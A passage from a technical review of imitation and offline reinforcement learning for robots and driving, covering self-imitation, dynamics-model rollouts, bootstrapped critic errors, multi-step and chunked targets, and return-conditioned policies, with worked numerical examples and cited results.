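*Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, using a method that closely resembles DAgger. Each round adds new situations to all the earlier ones, but the program keeps only those from before the first infraction. Some of these situations have no target path, and training instead penalises any plan that brings the car within 30 cm of the road edge or of another road user in its path. For the others, the program starts from the speeds in the policy's own plan and only raises them, because the original model tended to slow to a stop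 and the benchmark penalises slow driving. These targets therefore reflect the benchmark's scoring as well as good driving.

*LaWanle* (2026) examines why driving models fail at simple turns. Training on recovery data helped the policy when the simulator pushed the car off course during the approach, but not on turns that the policy drove undisturbed. On 57 undisturbed turns, none of the retrained versions had a clearly different pass rate from the control, and each left the road on between 6 and 11 turns, compared with 1 for the control. Training a policy to recover from one kind of error may therefore not help it with the errors it makes on its own. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) adds that recovery is impossible from some of the situations a policy produces, so corrections there only add noise to the training data.

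### Robots that imitate their own successes

The easiest targets to collect come from the robot's own attempts. It tries the task many times, a detector marks each attempt as a success or failure, and the policy trains on the actions from its successful attempts alongside the original demonstrations. In this added data, the policy produces both the situations and the actions, and the only outside information is the success or failure label on each attempt.

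Mirchandani and colleagues tested whether training on a robot's own successes improves its performance, using seven tasks, two of them on a real robot, and more than 100 hours of autonomous data collection. On average, this training raised performance by 10 to 20 per cent. The gain usually levelled off as the data grew, repeated rounds often added nothing, and on one simulated insertion task the extra data sometimes lowered performance. A few more human demonstrations were consistently more useful than even ten times as much autonomous data.

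The method also saved less human work than its name suggests. Mirchandani and colleagues started with sock folding, where a policy trained on 250 demonstrations succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. Simple rules about the sock's shape misjudged around a fifth of the outcomes. A trained detector was still wrong about 15 per cent of the time, even after people had labelled some 700 attempts by hand. The team switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook. Success was easy to detect, but the mitt got stuck or fell out of reach about once in 100 attempts until they tied a string to it. It also changed shape with use, so the same policy did worse as the day went on and recovered after the mitt had been left unused for several hours. For the main experiments, they used two other tasks, hanging a roll of tape and placing a nut on a peg.

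When a detector has a 15 per cent error rate, failures can make up much more than 15 per cent of the attempts it accepts as successes. Suppose it is equally unreliable on successes and failures, and the policy succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts. The detector accepts about 25 of the successes and about 10 of the 70 failures, so nearly three-tenths of the attempts the policy learns to repeat are failures.

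Even a perfect detector misses errors made along the way if it checks only the result. For the tape and the nut, the detector checked the colour of certain pixels and whether the gripper had opened. An attempt in which the arm knocked against the hook would still pass, and the policy would learn the knock as part of the task. Recorded demonstrations can also contain such knocks, but a person demonstrating a task usually tries not to hit things.

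Keeping only successful attempts also favours what the robot can already do. If it succeeds nine times in ten from easy starting positions and once in ten from hard ones, equal numbers of attempts produce nine easy examples for every hard one. In the tape task, the successful starting positions became more concentrated, and the paths became straighter and more alike. Failures show where the robot needs help, but not how to succeed there. New human demonstrations from places where the robot had failed helped more than the same number from random places, while more of the robot's own successes near its failures brought no extra benefit.

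Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, found much larger gains from a different use of the robot's own behaviour. They started with π0.5, a model that follows written instructions. On their two-armed robot, it reached for the right object but never grasped it. Training it on thirty human demonstrations of picking up a cube, 2.2 minutes in all, taught it to grasp, but it then stopped placing objects where instructed.

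The researchers therefore ran the original model on pick-and-place instructions and also trained on its actions, although none of its grasps had succeeded. They discarded attempts that never approached the right object or that made unsafe contact, such as wedging the gripper against the rim of a basket. The table gives success rates in 20 trials of each task.

| Training data | Pick up a cube | Pick and place | Put laundry in a basket (partial success) |
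|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no extra training | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Human picking only | 65% | 0% | 10% |
| Human picking and the model's own attempts | 90% | 55% | 40% |
| Human demonstrations of every task | 95% | 65% | 90% |

The rise from 65 to 90 per cent, or from 13 successes to 18, could be chance, but the rise in placing from 0 successes to 11 is very unlikely to be. Failed attempts can help because the policy can learn from them which object to approach and where to take it, while it learns how to close the gripper from the human data. The model that produces the targets also stays frozen, so its errors pass to the new policy once and do not grow from round to round.

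The situations in the training data mattered as much as the actions. When Garg and colleagues trained on actions the original model produced for states from human recordings, success fell to zero. The policy also learned some faults from its training data. It sometimes picked up an object it had just placed, because no example showed what to do afterwards, and it tended to release laundry at the edge of the basket. In a control experiment where the attempts were carelessly filtered, the policy did worse than with human data alone. People still had to choose the instructions and check the attempts, so the 2.2 minutes do not include all the human effort.

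### Dynamics models that receive their own predictions

During training, a dynamics model normally receives a recorded state as input at every step. But to predict several steps ahead, it has to use each prediction as the next input, and its errors build up much as a cloned policy's do, even if no robot moves.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes *Data as Demonstrator*, a 2015 remedy that applies DAgger's idea to prediction. The model starts from a recorded state and predicts a whole sequence. Each predicted state becomes a new training input, with the recorded state for the following step as its target. The recording therefore supplies the targets, as the expert does in DAgger.

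Suppose a robot pushes a cup 10 mm per step, so the cup's recorded positions are 0, 10, 20 and 30 mm, but the model predicts 11 mm per step and gets 0, 11, 22 and 33 mm. The new training pairs, 11 → 20 and 22 → 30, match a predicted position with the next recorded one. A model that learns these pairs moves the cup 9 mm from 11 mm and 8 mm from 22 mm, which returns it to the recorded path instead of letting it drift further away.

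But a real cup at 11 mm would move to 21 mm, not 20. The target describes what followed the recorded state, and the model is now in a different one. Training therefore gives up some single-step accuracy to reduce drift over many steps. This is reasonable while the predictions stay near the recording. Once they move far from it, the target no longer makes sense, which is why Zhang, Karkus and colleagues kept their rollouts close to the log.

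*Apollo World* (2026) uses the same approach in a large model that simulates traffic. In its second stage of training, the model predicts each road user's most likely movement, takes the resulting positions as its next input, and compares the whole predicted path with the recorded one. The loss from this comparison is added to the original training loss on recorded inputs.

A simpler precaution is to predict only a few steps at a time. In *short branched rollouts*, the model starts from many different recorded states and predicts a few steps from each. In the unstable case of the one-line model, the deviation was about 45 metres after 50 steps but only 7.4 mm after five. Ten branches of five steps give as many predicted steps as one rollout of 50, with much smaller errors. The disadvantage is that the predicted states are never more than a few steps from a recorded one, and a critic has to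 estimate all the later consequences.

Large video models have not removed the problem. In *World-Value-Action Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that learned simulators give unreliable training data in complex or unfamiliar scenes because their errors compound. Instead of training a policy inside the simulation, they use predicted video to help choose actions at run time. The model is trained on recorded targets for the video, the estimate of its value and the actions, and a hand-written rule supplies the rewards. But the model generates video piece by piece from its own earlier output, so its errors can still enter its later inputs despite the recorded targets.

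*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) avoids the chain of predictions. Its model takes a number n as an extra input and directly predicts the state n steps ahead, assuming that the robot follows a given policy. On 100 simulated tasks, an offline learning method based on this model had an average success rate 14 per cent higher than the strongest alternative.

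Targets are hard to find because the dataset shows where someone else's actions led, not where the new policy's would. Chung and colleagues use the recorded next state as the target for one-step predictions (n = 1). The target for n + 1 steps is the model's own n-step prediction from the recorded next state. Predictions for large n are inaccurate early in training, so the method starts with short horizons and gradually lengthens them up to a maximum. The model can look ahead without taking its own predictions as inputs only because training uses them as targets.

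## Bootstrapped targets: how a value estimate inherits its own errors

When a critic's training targets include its own estimates, error can enter the next target in three ways, all visible in a single update.

To choose between actions, a policy needs a critic that scores actions as well as states. Write Q(x, a) for the estimated return after taking action a in state x. In *Q-learning*, the classic way to train such a critic, the target for a recorded step from xₜ to xₜ₊₁ is

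rₜ + γ maxₐ Q(xₜ₊₁, a)

The maximum picks the action with the highest estimate, which is often one that the critic overrates. Some of the actions compared may never have occurred in the data. The target then changes the estimate for xₜ, which is used in the target for the step before. With continuous commands, a program cannot compare every action, so a policy supplies one instead. Training pushes that policy towards actions with high estimates, so it also tends to choose actions that the critic overrates.

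### Choosing the best of several noisy estimates

Suppose a robot has ten possible actions in some state, each with a true value of 0. The critic's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Any one estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the ten is almost always too high, by about 1.54 on average. With two actions, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.56 on average, and with 100 actions, by about 2.51.

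*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) showed that this overestimation occurs whether the errors come from noise in the environment, a poorly fitting network, too little training or any other source. The errors need not be independent. If m actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates add up to zero but have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), which is a third for ten actions and C = 1.

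In practice, a critic's overestimation varies between states and actions, so it can change the ranking of the actions and make the policy worse. Overestimating everything by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested DQN, a version of Q-learning with a deep network, on Atari video games. DQN's estimates were sometimes far above the rewards that the finished policy collected, and in some games the scores dropped when the overestimation began.

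Their remedy uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to score it. If the two sets have independent errors, the second set's score is not inflated by the errors that led to the choice, and the average excess in the ten-action example falls from 1.54 to zero. Their algorithm, Double DQN, saves computation by using an older copy of the same network to score the action. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that the correction is only partial because the two copies share many errors.

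### Why a cost critic errs towards danger

When a policy exceeds its cost budget, training tries to reduce its expected cost by favouring actions with low cost estimates. It therefore tends to choose the action whose danger the critic underestimates most. Suppose ten actions each have a true expected cost of 2, the budget is 1, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest estimate is then 0.46 on average, which is 1.54 too low. About 82 per cent of the time, at least one action appears to meet the budget, although none does.

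In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) looked for this bias in two established safe-learning algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian. They compared each critic's estimates during training with the true cost, measured by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes. Both critics' estimates were consistently and significantly too low. These algorithms collect new data as they learn, so the bias does not require a fixed dataset. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports severe underestimation in a third algorithm, SAC-Lag, which also did poorly at staying within its cost limit.

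A cost critic also has to be more accurate than a reward critic. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that a reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, whereas a cost estimate has to be compared with a budget. Suppose two actions have true costs of 1.2 and 1.4, and the critic estimates them at 0.7 and 0.9. The ranking is correct, but both actions wrongly appear to meet a budget of 1.

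### Scoring actions that nobody recorded

A neural network outputs a number for any input, even one far from its training data. Suppose an arm moved at 0.1 to 0.3 metres per second in every recording, and the return rose steadily with speed, from 1 to 3. A critic that continues this trend gives a speed of 1 metre per second a score of 10, although the arm might hit the shelf at that speed. This action is selected because it has the highest score, and the target for the previous step then includes a 10 that the data doesn't support.

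In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this *extrapolation error* and gave three causes. The data may lack the action. They may contain the action but misrepresent how often each outcome follows it. Or the action may be so rare in the data that training gives it little weight, even though the new policy takes it often.

The experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and an actor-critic algorithm called DDPG. In one, two agents learned with the same algorithm from the same data over a million steps. One agent controlled the robot, and the other learned only from the recordings. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. Even when given a million steps of data from a trained expert, an agent soon preferred actions the expert would not have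 taken, and it failed to learn the task.

The two agents differed because only one could test its own mistakes. An agent in control that overrates an action will try it, get a worse result than it predicted and add that result to its data. An agent that learns only from recordings never gets this correction. For a cost critic, the correction is dangerous, because the robot learns that it has underestimated a hazard by running into it. Offline learning avoids such accidents during training but leaves the error in place until someone runs the policy.

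Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, found the same failure with another algorithm, SAC, on the running robot HalfCheetah. After training on expert data, the critic predicted enormous returns, while the policy's actual returns were negative. More data did not help, so this was not ordinary overfitting. Kumar and colleagues described how the error builds up with an inequality:

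error after update k ≤ new error in update k + γ × (largest expected error at the next state after update k − 1)

Training keeps the first term small for actions in the data, but the term can stay large indefinitely for other actions because training never compares their value estimates with anything.

### Passing errors back step by step

The second term of this inequality adds error even if every action is in the data. Suppose each update leaves the estimate a small amount b below its target, perhaps because the network cannot fit its targets exactly. The estimate at the last step is then too low by b. One step earlier, the error is b + γb, and with n steps remaining it is b(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹). As n grows, this sum approaches b/(1 − γ), which is 100b when γ = 0.99.

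A *multi-step target* uses several recorded rewards before it turns to the critic. With ten steps, the target is

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ⁹rₜ₊₉ + γ¹⁰Q(xₜ₊₁₀, aₜ₊₁₀)

An error now passes through one update for every ten steps of the episode, so the limit is b/(1 − γ¹⁰), or about 10.5b. The table assumes the same b for both kinds of target.

| Steps from the end | Error with one-step targets | Error with ten-step targets |
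|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6b | 1.0b |
| 100 | 63b | 6.6b |
| 500 | 99b | 10.4b |
| No limit | 100b | 10.5b |

If b is a hundredth of a collision, then 500 steps from the end, a one-step critic underestimates the future cost by almost one collision, and a ten-step critic by about a tenth of one.

Random errors that average out to zero grow more slowly than a constant bias because they partly cancel. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (Song, Park and Lee, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the mean square of the accumulated error is at most σ²/(1 − γ²), where σ² is the mean square of the error in a single update. At γ = 0.99, the typical accumulated error is therefore at most about 7σ, whereas a constant bias grows a hundredfold. But choosing the highest estimate turns zero-mean noise into bias. If every state offered ten equal actions with fresh unit noise at each update, the overestimate would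 settle at 1.54γ/(1 − γ), or about 152 at the same γ. Real critics are less regular than this, but noise can inflate their estimates in the same way.

### A thousand times more data

If a lack of data caused these errors, larger datasets would fix them. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this on four simulated robot tasks from the OGBench benchmark. In one, an arm rearranges eight cubes. In two others, it solves a puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, where pressing a button also switches its neighbours. In the fourth, a humanoid finds its way through a giant maze. The datasets ranged from the usual one million recorded steps to one billion.

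The researchers removed as many other difficulties as they could. The policies received exact positions instead of images, and the goals resembled those in the data. They tried plain behaviour cloning and three offline reinforcement learning methods. None of the four solved all the tasks even with a billion steps, and all four failed completely on the eight-cube task. Success rates often levelled off far below 100 per cent. On shorter tasks, with two cubes or 16 buttons, the same methods generally improved as the data grew, which suggests that task length was the obstacle.

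To examine the critic more closely, Park and colleagues built a "combination lock", an artificial task with 256 to 4,096 states in a row and two actions in each. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The data covered every state and action evenly, so extrapolation error could not arise. One critic learned from one-step targets and another from 64-step targets. On the longest lock, information from the final state has to pass through about 4,096 updates to reach the start with one-step targets, and about 64 with 64-step targets.

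The two critics matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step critic had much larger errors relative to the true values. These errors grew with distance from the end of the lock, and the critic's performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Training reduces the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between an estimate and its target, and engineers normally monitor it. This error can stay low while the estimates are badly wrong, just as a cloned policy can have a low held-out error and still drive off the road.

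Park and colleagues then tried to repair one-step learning on the robot tasks without lengthening its targets. They made nine kinds of change:

- larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters (about 35 times the original size)
- Transformers in place of plain networks
- a policy that can represent more complex behaviour
- ten critics instead of two
- a penalty on large weights
- lower learning rates
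- slower updates of the copy of the critic that computes the targets
- larger batches
- training for five times as long

Several of these helped in the humanoid maze, but none helped much across all four tasks. Multi-step targets did improve results on many of the tasks, with the same networks and training objective. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might still succeed, but the largest network they tried took eight days to train.

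Bootstrapping was only part of the problem. Plain behaviour cloning, which has no critic, also failed on the hardest task. A version that first chose an intermediate goal and then the actions to reach it did better. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of directly learning the right action for a distant goal. Their method, SHARSA, combines intermediate goals with multi-step targets. Across its two versions, SHARSA was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them all.

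### The same network with true and bootstrapped targets

Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of target on a problem small enough for them to calculate every true value. An agent moves left or right along a chain of 15 states and earns a reward at the right-hand end. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9. In the first test, the critic learned from the true values. In the second, it learned from bootstrapped targets and 500 recorded steps of random movement, although the policy it was evaluating always moves right.

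Both tests varied how freely training could change the network. The random starting weights stayed frozen, and training changed only a correction to them, whose *rank* limits how complicated it can be. At rank 1, training adjusts about 1,100 numbers, compared with 82,000 in the full network.

The full network had the lowest error when the targets were true values, but the order reversed with bootstrapped targets, and rank 1 did best. A flexible network can fit good targets more closely, but it can also fit the errors in targets that it helped to produce. However, the first test also covered all states and actions evenly, while the second used data from a different policy, so we cannot attribute the whole reversal to bootstrapping.

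The pattern also appeared on seven difficult simulated walking and running tasks. Limiting the updates raised the average return with a large critic from 720 to 777 but left it at 701 with a smaller one. As with the combination lock, agreement with the bootstrapped targets did not reliably show how good a critic was. On one robot task, the limited critic produced the highest return but did not have the lowest temporal-difference error on held-out data.

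### Pessimism

The simplest protection is to assume the worse of several estimates. Many algorithms train two reward critics and put the lower estimate in the target, which offsets the tendency to pick overrated actions. Copying this rule unchanged to a cost critic would make matters worse, because the lower cost estimate is the more optimistic one. A pessimistic cost critic needs an upper estimate instead, such as

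average of the critics' estimates + k × their standard deviation

Both *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *Don't Trade Off Safety* use a bound of this kind. If five critics estimate an action's cost at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the average of 0.9 is within a budget of 1, but the upper estimate with k = 1 is 1.04, which exceeds it.

The spread measures only how much the critics disagree. If all five learned from the same recordings and extend the same misleading trend, they can agree on a wrong answer. A larger k gives more protection but rules out more policies, including some that are safe and useful.

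Gao and colleagues apply pessimism more selectively. Their method, MICE, stores states where the robot recently incurred a cost and adds an extra cost to similar states. It reduces the extra cost when the critic starts to overestimate, which it detects by comparing the critic's estimates with the costs the current policy actually incurs. This comparison requires new trials. MICE also cannot detect a danger that the robot has not yet encountered.

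### Learning only from actions in the data

A second kind of remedy keeps unrecorded actions out of the targets. BCQ, a method proposed by Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a model to generate actions like those in the data and uses the critic to choose only among these, with small adjustments. They proved that the basic version of this idea, in a deterministic problem with finitely many states, does at least as well as the policy that collected the data when starting from any state in the data.

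How closely a policy should follow the data is a matter of judgement. If the recorded robot moved at random, a policy that must imitate it will also move at random, even though the data may show which actions work. Kumar and colleagues therefore allow any action that was reasonably likely in the data, without requiring the policy to choose it as often as the recorded robot did. Early methods of this kind had limited success. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when a single policy had collected all the data, even algorithms designed for fixed datasets did no better than that policy.

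*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) never evaluates the critic on actions outside the data. It trains a second function, V, to estimate the value of the better recorded actions in each state, and uses rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) as the critic's target. Training gives V's underestimates more weight than its overestimates. Suppose two actions appear equally often in a state and have values of 0 and 1. With equal weights, V settles at 0.5. With weights of 0.9 for underestimates and 0.1 for overestimates, it settles at 0.9, close to the value of the better action, without a search over all possible actions.

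*Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Choi and Hong, 2026) compares IQL with TD3+BC. TD3+BC penalises its policy for straying from the data but still uses that policy's actions in the critic's targets. The paper's method, RAPO, can train one policy to control the robot and another to supply actions for the targets, and it adjusts separately how closely each follows the data. The table gives normalized scores, where higher is better. In the maze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal.

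| Tasks | TD3+BC | IQL | TD3+BC with RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine running, hopping and walking tasks | 80.8 | 78.6 | 91.7 |
| Small maze | 90.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 |
| Large maze | 0.0 | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| All six maze tasks | 31.7 | 55.4 | 70.0 |

TD3+BC did better than IQL when the goal was near but never succeeded in the large maze, as one would expect if errors from the policy's own actions accumulate over a long route. The algorithms also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate this cause.

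Restricting the actions does not stop errors from passing backwards. In the tests by Park and colleagues, IQL was one of the methods that failed to improve with a billion steps of data. It also keeps a mild form of the selection problem, because a function that gives more weight to higher estimates also gives more weight to overestimates.

### Longer recorded segments

Multi-step targets reduce the number of times an error passes through the critic, but they mix two policies. The rewards inside the segment come from the recorded actions, while the estimate at its end concerns the new policy. Chung and colleagues note that this makes it unclear which policy the critic is evaluating. The target can therefore overstate or understate the new policy's risk. If the recorded operator clumsily knocked a box on the third step, the target for the first action includes the cost of a collision that the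 new policy might avoid. If the operator braked for a pedestrian, the target contains no cost, although the new policy might have driven on.

A *chunked critic* avoids part of this mismatch by scoring a whole sequence of actions, Q(xₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁), so the recorded rewards come from exactly the actions it scores. But it values each sequence as if the robot had to finish it whatever happened on the way. In a changing environment, even a perfectly trained chunked critic can therefore undervalue a state where a robot could do well by reacting at every step.

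Chunk-Guided Q-Learning (CGQ), from Song and colleagues, trains both a one-step critic and a chunked critic. The one-step critic learns from its usual targets, with an added penalty for differing from the chunked critic's estimates. Only the one-step critic guides the final policy, which can still respond at every step. The table shows percentage success rates on OGBench tasks, with datasets much smaller than a billion steps. All the methods share the same basic algorithm.

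| Tasks | One-step critic | Multi-step targets | Chunked critic and policy | CGQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange three cubes | 10 | 23 | 83 | 94 |
| Nine-button puzzle | 100 | 98 | 63 | 99 |
| Manipulation, average | 38 | 35 | 57 | 76 |
| Humanoid in a medium maze | 58 | 23 | 4 | 34 |
| Navigation, average | 49 | 24 | 8 | 35 |

Compared with one-step learning, CGQ doubled the average success rate in manipulation but reduced it in navigation. Song and colleagues suggest that walking requires quick reactions, which makes chunked policies hard to learn. The chunked critic then becomes unreliable and passes its errors to the one-step critic. Results also depend heavily on the strength of the penalty, which may need to be adjusted for a new task.

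Plain multi-step targets did slightly worse than one-step targets in the manipulation tasks here, unlike in the much larger study by Park and colleagues. Park and colleagues warn that such targets assume nearly optimal behaviour within each short segment. The benefit of a longer segment depends on how well the recorded robot behaved during it.

### When a short segment hides the answer

Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that learning from short segments can discard information that no amount of data restores. In their smallest example, an agent chooses L or R at the start, then passes through a series of steps with no further choices. At the end it receives a reward of 1 for L or 0 for R. If the learner sees only segments that begin after the choice and stop before the reward, they look the same whichever choice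 the agent made, so the learner has no basis for preferring L, even with infinite data and a perfect network.

A second example concerns short-sighted goals. At each of four steps, an agent can act greedily and earn 1 or wait and earn nothing. If it was greedy even once, it loses 10 at the end. Being greedy every time earns 4 over the four steps but −6 overall, while always waiting earns 0. A learner that adds up only the first four rewards ranks the greedy policy higher. The same problem arises with a delivery robot that saves time by cutting corners until it hits someone.

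These examples do not refute the results with multi-step targets. The first relies on segments that leave out the decisive action, and the second on a sum that ignores everything after the segment. A multi-step target includes the first action and ends with an estimate of the rewards that follow the segment. If the state records whether the agent has been greedy, the critic can learn that states recording greed end badly and lower its estimates for the choices that led to them.

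The objection is stronger when the robot's observations do not reveal the earlier choice. Suppose a robot either tightens a screw properly or strips its thread, then fits a cover over it, and a final test shows whether the joint holds. Once the cover is on, both cases look the same. If each choice appears in half of the recordings, a bootstrapped critic learns that a covered joint is worth 0.5 and assigns that value to both actions. This happens with one-step targets and with any multi-step target that stops before the test. The full recorded return is 1 for the properly tightened screw and 0 for the stripped one.

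## Recorded outcomes as targets: what they fix and what they lose

A critic that learns from full recorded outcomes never uses its own estimates as targets, so it avoids the bias that builds up over hundreds of bootstrapped updates. There are two main ways to learn from these outcomes. One trains a critic on Monte Carlo targets and uses it to choose actions. The other uses no critic and trains the policy to predict which action was taken, given the return that followed. Both lose information that bootstrapping can use. The second can also credit an action for a good return that was due to luck, which matters a great deal for safety.

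### A critic trained on what happened

Fitting a critic to Monte Carlo targets is ordinary regression, so the error on held-out recordings measures how far the estimates are from real outcomes. The temporal-difference error of a bootstrapped critic does not measure this distance.

Recorded outcomes are noisy targets. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* quantifies this noise for a critic that estimates the probability p that a robot will complete its task. Each recorded target is either 1 or 0, with a variance of p(1 − p). The ideal bootstrapped target is the true probability of success one step later, which has the same average but varies less. Suppose p is 0.5, and the next step will change it to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The recorded target then has a variance of 0.25, and the bootstrapped target has a variance of 0.01. Estimating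 p with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 recorded outcomes, or 100 bootstrapped targets if the critic's estimates for the next step are exact.

Noise is a particular problem with rare accidents. Suppose one approach to a shelf ends in a collision once in 1,000 runs on average. Even with 1,000 recordings of that approach, there is a 37 per cent chance that none contains a collision, in which case a Monte Carlo critic learns a cost of 0. Bootstrapping can help if other trajectories pass through the same later states. Suppose ten recordings start on an unusual path and then join a corridor that 5,000 others also use. The Monte Carlo targets at the start of the path reflect only ten outcomes, while the bootstrapped targets use the critic's estimate for the corridor, which is trained on all the recordings that pass through it.

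A Monte Carlo critic estimates the return from taking an action and then following the recorded controller. Choosing the action with the highest estimated return therefore improves the policy only once.

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) proves that several rounds of improvement can do much better than one when the recorded controller rarely took the best actions. On seven Atari games, a method with a single round did significantly worse than full offline reinforcement learning, even though the researchers had tuned it by running it in the games. Its critic used bootstrapped targets but estimated the value of the recorded behaviour, as a Monte Carlo critic does. The shortfall therefore comes from stopping after one round, and using recorded targets instead would not remove it.

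### Asking a policy for a return

The second approach trains a policy on recorded actions, as in behaviour cloning, but also gives the policy the return that followed each action as an input. After training, an operator asks for a high return and the policy produces the actions that usually preceded one. The idea dates from 2019 work on robots and game-playing agents that collect their own data. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied it to fixed datasets, using the type of network found in language models.

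The Decision Transformer treats a trajectory as a repeating sequence of return-to-go (the reward still to be earned), state and action, and learns to predict each action from the items before it. At run time, the operator supplies the desired return and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives, so a target of 10 becomes 7 after a reward of 3. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 on the Atari game Breakout, compared with 211.1 for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a leading bootstrapped method that deliberately keeps its value estimates low. Later work found that a plain two-layer network could do as well as a transformer on most tasks, with much less computation.

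Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, showed what such a policy learns if it has unlimited data. Let β(a | s) be the probability that the recorded controller took action a in state s, and let g be the requested return. The policy then chooses a with probability

β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

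A policy trained on recorded outcomes starts from how often each action appears in the data and gives more weight to actions that outcome g often followed. Its formula does not include an estimate of an action's average result.

They proved that the policy comes close to the requested return under three conditions. A share α of the recordings from the starting state must have achieved that return. At each step, the chance that the world departs from its usual response to an action must be at most ε. And the program must reduce the target by each reward received, as the Decision Transformer does. The average shortfall is then at most

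ε(1/α + 2)H²

for a task of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. In a fully deterministic world, ε is zero and so is the shortfall. With ε = 0.001, H = 10 and a return that one recording in ten achieved, the limit is 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one recording in 100 achieved it, the limit rises to 10.2 and guarantees nothing. A rare return is more likely to have been luck.

Requesting a higher return than any in the recordings doesn't help. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance followed the requested return up to about the best one in the dataset, then fell sharply. An operator who raises the target to get a faster robot may therefore get a worse one, and cannot tell where the drop begins without running the robot.

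### A lucky shortcut

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The shortcut earns a return of 10 but leads to a collision in 10 per cent of runs. The safe route earns 8 and never leads to a collision. Half of the recordings show each route. The table shows how two training methods use these recordings to teach a policy to avoid collisions.

| | Shortcut | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all recordings | 50% | 50% |
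| Chance of return 10 and no collision | 90% | 0% |
| Choice when asked for return 10 and no collision | 100% | 0% |
| Chance of no collision, whatever the return | 90% | 100% |
| Choice after cloning only collision-free recordings | 47% | 53% |

A policy asked for a return of 10 without a collision takes the shortcut every time, because only the shortcut ever produced that result. One run in ten then ends in a collision, twice the rate in the recordings. The request for no collision has no effect on the world, since it only selects the recordings in which the robot was lucky. (The Constrained Decision Transformer, which the next section compares with other methods, accepts a target cost alongside the target return, so an operator can make exactly this request.)

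Removing every recording with a collision lowers the cloned policy's collision rate only from 5 to 4.7 per cent. Nine-tenths of the shortcut runs remain, so the policy still takes the shortcut 0.45/0.95, or 47 per cent, of the time. If the robot then recorded new runs with each cloned policy and filtered them the same way, it would take 28 rounds of filtering to bring the shortcut below 5 per cent of runs.

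An accurate cost critic would estimate 0.1 collisions for the shortcut and 0 for the safe route, so a policy required to keep its expected cost below 0.05 could not take the shortcut every time. The critic could learn from the same recordings, using only Monte Carlo targets. Unlike the return-conditioned policy, it averages the good and bad outcomes of each action before an action is chosen. It needs enough data, because 20 recordings of the shortcut have a 12 per cent chance of containing no collisions.

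*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tested a similar case with a gambling game. One of its three actions always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. If the recorded player chose at random, a third of the recordings with a return of 1 come from that gamble. A policy given a target return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is −2.5 × ⅓ + 1 × ⅔, or about −0.17.

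Requesting a lower return sometimes solves the problem. In the delivery example, a request for 8 selects the safe route. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a case where no request works. A good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, but the recorded controller chose the good action only a tenth of the time. The two actions are therefore equally common among recordings with a return of 1 (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1). A policy asked for 1 chooses between them at random and averages 0.5, while always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Requesting 0, the only other possible return, gives a worse result.

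Paster and colleagues proved that a policy of this kind can reliably achieve a target only if the target carries no information about chance events. Given the actions, learning that the target was reached must not change the probability of how the environment responded. "Took the safe route" meets this condition, but "took the shortcut and hit nothing" does not, because hitting nothing depends partly on chance. Conditioning on the second kind of target leads to the form of self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues warned of in return-conditioned policies.

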